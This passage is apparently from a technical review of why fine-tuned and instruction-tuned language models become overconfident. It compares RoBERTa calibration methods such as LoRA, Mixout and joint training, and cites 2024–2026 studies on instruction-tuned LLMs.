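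He et al. also tracked confidence during training. It rose on QQP, on TwitterPPDB and on unrelated passages from WikiText-103. It was highest on the Wikipedia passages throughout, reaching nearly 100% after three passes through the data. They treat this as a clear failure, but it would be less clear if the model was answering "not a paraphrase", because an ordinary Wikipedia passage is not a pair of sentences with the same meaning.

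### Methods that hold on to the pre-trained model

If lost features cause the overconfidence, methods that preserve them should reduce it. He et al. tested several such methods, which other researchers had developed mainly to save computation or make fine-tuning more stable.

Three of these methods freeze all the original weights and train only a small number of new ones. An adapter, in the original sense, is a small module added after each part of a transformer layer. He et al. applied LoRA to the attention weights. Prefix tuning adds learned vectors to the keys and values in each attention layer, as if the text had a few extra tokens at the start.

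Two other methods train all the weights but keep them close to where they started. Pre-trained weight decay adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

$q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer, $w$ and $w_0$ are the current and pre-trained weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards $w_0$. Mixout replaces a randomly chosen share of the weights with their pre-trained values at each training step. He et al. tried shares from 10% to 90% and used 90% for all three tasks.

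Their own method, joint training, keeps the model practising its original task. At each step, the model classifies labelled examples and also predicts hidden words in unlabelled text. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y \mid x) - \alpha_{\text{mlm}} \sum_{i \in M} \log p(u_i \mid u_{\setminus M})$$

where $u$ is the unlabelled text, $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $u_{\setminus M}$ is the text that remains visible, and $\alpha_{\text{mlm}}$ sets the weight of the word-prediction task. The unlabelled text can come from the task's own dataset or from WikiText-103.

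A second version replaces the correct word with the pre-trained model's own prediction as the target. Suppose the text is "She waited at the bus stop" and the program hides "bus". The simple loss pushes the probability of "bus" towards 100%. If the pre-trained model gave "bus" 70% and "tram" 10%, the second version trains the new model to reproduce those probabilities. This is a form of distillation, and the full loss is

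$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y \mid x) + \alpha_{\text{mlm}} \sum_{i \in M} \text{KL}\bigl(p_0(u_i \mid u_{\setminus M})\,\|\,p(u_i \mid u_{\setminus M})\bigr) + \beta\,\lVert f(x)\rVert$$

where $p_0$ is the pre-trained model's prediction and $f(x)$ is the model's internal representation of the labelled text. The last term discourages large representations. The published formula has the wrong sign on the second and third terms. Minimising it as printed would drive the model away from its pre-trained predictions.

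The next table gives the results in the same format as the first.

| Method | In-domain average | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 87.95 / 1.98 | 79.17 / 1.98 | 85.63 / 9.84 | 43.94 / 11.13 | 7.65 |
| LoRA | 86.14 / 2.48 | 77.52 / 1.70 | 85.51 / 8.55 | 43.17 / 4.38 | 4.88 |
| Prefix tuning | 85.80 / 2.45 | 76.09 / 1.53 | 85.26 / 8.02 | 42.86 / 5.76 | 5.10 |
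| Pre-trained weight decay | 88.40 / 1.42 | 78.35 / 0.87 | 85.28 / 8.01 | 42.73 / 8.21 | 5.70 |
| Mixout | 87.88 / 1.22 | 78.82 / 1.14 | 83.69 / 5.75 | 45.15 / 7.52 | 4.80 |
| Joint training, task text | 88.95 / 0.72 | 79.85 / 1.26 | 86.67 / 6.49 | 43.75 / 7.64 | 5.13 |
| Joint training, WikiText, distillation | 88.58 / 1.31 | 79.36 / 1.20 | 86.50 / 1.27 | 44.78 / 5.23 | 2.57 |
| The same with label smoothing | 88.60 / 1.15 | 80.00 / 1.90 | 86.38 / 2.21 | 44.08 / 1.62 | 1.91 |

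### Frozen weights are not enough

The adapter leaves all the original weights unchanged, but its average out-of-domain ECE is 7.65, the same as in the rerun of standard fine-tuning. It is better calibrated than the rerun on MNLI but worse on HellaSWAG, where its ECE is 11.13 compared with 8.80.

LoRA and prefix tuning calibrate RoBERTa much better on HellaSWAG, though perhaps only because they make it less confident in general. On SWAG, the dataset the models trained on, ECE rises from 1.38 to 5.12 with LoRA and 4.20 with prefix tuning, and accuracy falls by three to four points. As with label smoothing, underconfidence on SWAG would explain both changes in calibration.

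In Desai and Durrett's tests, standard RoBERTa with temperature scaling had an ECE of 1.46 on MNLI and 7.86 on TwitterPPDB, lower on both than any of the three frozen-weight methods.

Results on larger models support the same conclusion. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B with an ordinary low-rank adapter was badly overconfident on MMLU. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reports that the same combination was only modestly worse calibrated in-domain than the model with Bayesian methods, but that it also became overconfident on other new domains, in predictions with 70% to 90% confidence.

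Keeping the weights close to their starting values gives mixed results. Pre-trained weight decay has the lowest ECE of any method on MNLI, 0.87, but it improves HellaSWAG by only 0.6 points. Mixout raises accuracy on HellaSWAG by about two points and lowers it on TwitterPPDB by about two and a half. These methods are simple to add. Weight decay takes no extra time, but Mixout takes 2.4 times as long as standard fine-tuning on SNLI and QQP, and 1.5 times as long on SWAG.

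### Whether joint training beats guided mixup

He et al. write that their joint training methods "outperform previous calibration methods in ECE across three tasks simultaneously". This is true only if different versions are chosen for different datasets. Guided mixup's out-of-domain ECEs are 1.37 on MNLI, 3.96 on TwitterPPDB and 1.86 on HellaSWAG. Joint training on task text beats it only on MNLI. The version with WikiText and distillation beats it on MNLI and TwitterPPDB but has an ECE of 5.23 on HellaSWAG. Adding label smoothing fixes the HellaSWAG result but raises the ECE on MNLI to 1.90.

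The claim holds in-domain for joint training on task text, which has a lower ECE than guided mixup on all three datasets. But in He and colleagues' own experiments, pre-trained weight decay has a lower ECE than every joint version on MNLI.

The version with label smoothing probably matches guided mixup overall. Its higher ECE on MNLI is weak evidence of a difference, because guided mixup's standard deviation there is 1.7, and the 0.24-point advantage on HellaSWAG is also small enough to be noise. The version with label smoothing is 1.1 points more accurate on MNLI and 2.7 points more accurate on HellaSWAG, though the newer training settings may explain part of that difference.

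Label smoothing may explain most of the HellaSWAG result. In Desai and Durrett's experiment, label smoothing alone gave RoBERTa an ECE of 2.14, close to the 1.62 from joint training with smoothing. The smoothed SWAG model also trained at five times the usual learning rate. He et al. did not run label smoothing without joint training, so their table does not separate the effects of the two.

On TwitterPPDB, joint training with WikiText and distillation, without label smoothing, lowered ECE from 10.09 to 1.27 (standard deviation 0.39). If the standard model's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence fell by at least eight points on TwitterPPDB but by only two to four on QQP. Temperature scaling fitted in-domain could not produce this difference. Distillation contributed to the improvement, since ECE was 2.86 without it.

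However, He and colleagues may have used labelled tweets to choose the settings. Their appendix says they searched for joint training's settings "with the ID/OD validation set", meaning held-out data from both the original and the new domain. The search covered eight weights for the word-prediction loss, six shares of hidden words and six strengths for the penalty on large representations, which allows 288 combinations, not counting label smoothing. For the three frozen-weight methods, they tuned only the learning rate and chose it by in-domain accuracy. Some of joint training's advantage could therefore come from better tuning, and a developer without labels from the new domain could not repeat that search.

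Like guided mixup, joint training takes about twice as long as standard fine-tuning on SNLI and QQP. It takes 1.5 times as long on SWAG. Its best version also needs text similar to the pre-training data, which the developer of a closed model may not have released.

### Do preserved features explain the improvement?

The best evidence for the lost-features account is an experiment in which He and colleagues varied the weight of the word-prediction loss. As they raised it, the fine-tuned model's representations moved closer to the pre-trained ones, and ECE fell both in-domain and out-of-domain, though too high a weight reduced accuracy. The extra loss could still be lowering confidence in some way other than by preserving the pre-trained features.

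Another of their results shows that preserving the features needed to recognise unfamiliar text does not ensure low confidence on that text. After joint training on task text, the model's representations clearly separated unrelated Wikipedia passages from the other texts, but the model was still highly confident about those passages. Joint training on WikiText also preserved the information needed to recognise unfamiliar text, but it made the model much less confident, including on passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books that neither version used during fine-tuning.

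*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) casts further doubt on lost features as a general explanation. It studies classifiers that can recognise many classes and are then fine-tuned on only some of them. Accuracy on the remaining classes drops sharply, even though the features for those classes are intact and often distinguish them better than before. The damage here must lie in how the model turns its features into answers. These experiments concern classes missing from the fine-tuning data, so they do not directly contradict the findings on RoBERTa.

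Joint training's penalty on large representations also has little to do with preserving features. He et al. compare its effect to temperature scaling, and at high strengths it makes the model underconfident. They report that the penalty does little for standard fine-tuning, so it cannot explain all of joint training's improvement, but some of that improvement may come simply from lower confidence.

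### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The models behind chatbots show a similar pattern. Developers further train a pre-trained base model to follow requests, using example answers and often reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic graders prefer. This stage is instruction tuning in the broad sense.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They ran the instruction-tuned versions twice, first with the base model's plain prompt and then in the chat format that users normally see. The table gives accuracy and then ECE in percentage points.

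| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.81 / 6.64 | 68.77 / 11.76 | 69.12 / 16.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.04 / 5.72 | 78.60 / 7.96 | 79.30 / 10.87 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.72 / 4.25 | 69.82 / 23.95 | 72.98 / 24.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.40 / 3.97 | 82.11 / 11.34 | 83.16 / 13.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.47 / 6.19 | 56.95 / 38.35 | 58.14 / 42.14 |
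| Gemma 3 27B | 72.98 / 10.28 | 74.39 / 22.26 | 74.49 / 24.53 |

Instruction tuning raised ECE in all six models, by 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost three more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they count the probabilities of all four options, but their figures do not fit this. If Gemma 3 4B gave one option a probability of 100% on every question and was right 58% of the time, its ECE would be 21 over all four options and 42 over the chosen answers alone. The published value is 42. The figures therefore probably cover only the chosen answers, as the ECEs for RoBERTa do, although the task is very different.

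*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same deterioration in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Instruction tuning seems to raise confidence generally, just as fine-tuning on QQP raised RoBERTa's confidence on tweets and Wikipedia passages.

These results fit the first part of He and colleagues' account, that a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident through later training. They are weaker evidence that lost features cause this overconfidence. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 3.7 points on average with the plain prompt, so the models retained the knowledge needed to answer.

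A further experiment shows that some of the overconfidence depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be correct, presenting the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Depending on how they asked, confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The weights, question and answer were the same in both cases, so lost features cannot explain the difference. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 points without retraining. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a closed model, with a difference in ECE of 8 to 11 points.

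Other explanations focus on what the later training rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer. A model that always guesses therefore scores at least as well as one that sometimes answers "I don't know", so training for high scores encourages confident guesses.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a more theoretical reason. It predicts that, under certain conditions, models trained with cross-entropy loss will be well calibrated on data like their training data. This covers pre-training and fine-tuning on example answers. The theory makes no such prediction for reinforcement learning, which can therefore break calibration even if the model forgets nothing.

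But reinforcement learning may not be the whole cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests a related ability, making repeated random choices that match a target distribution. It measures total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. Instruction tuning increased this distance by 0.15 in a Llama model tuned with reinforcement learning and by 0.26 in a Mistral model whose public description mentions only training on example answers.

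The same paper also reports results for Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers started from the same base model as an instruction-tuned Qwen model but continued pre-training it on trillions of further tokens. Its distance from the target was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, so extensive further training did no harm as long as the model kept predicting ordinary text. This supports keeping word prediction in the fine-tuning loss, as joint training does, though the experiment measured random choices and not confidence in answers.

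RoBERTa's results are also compatible with the cross-entropy theory. Standard fine-tuning uses that loss, and the model's ECE is about 2 on data from the training domain. The theory doesn't predict good calibration on tweets for a model trained on Quora questions, so poor calibration there is consistent with it even if fine-tuning destroyed nothing.
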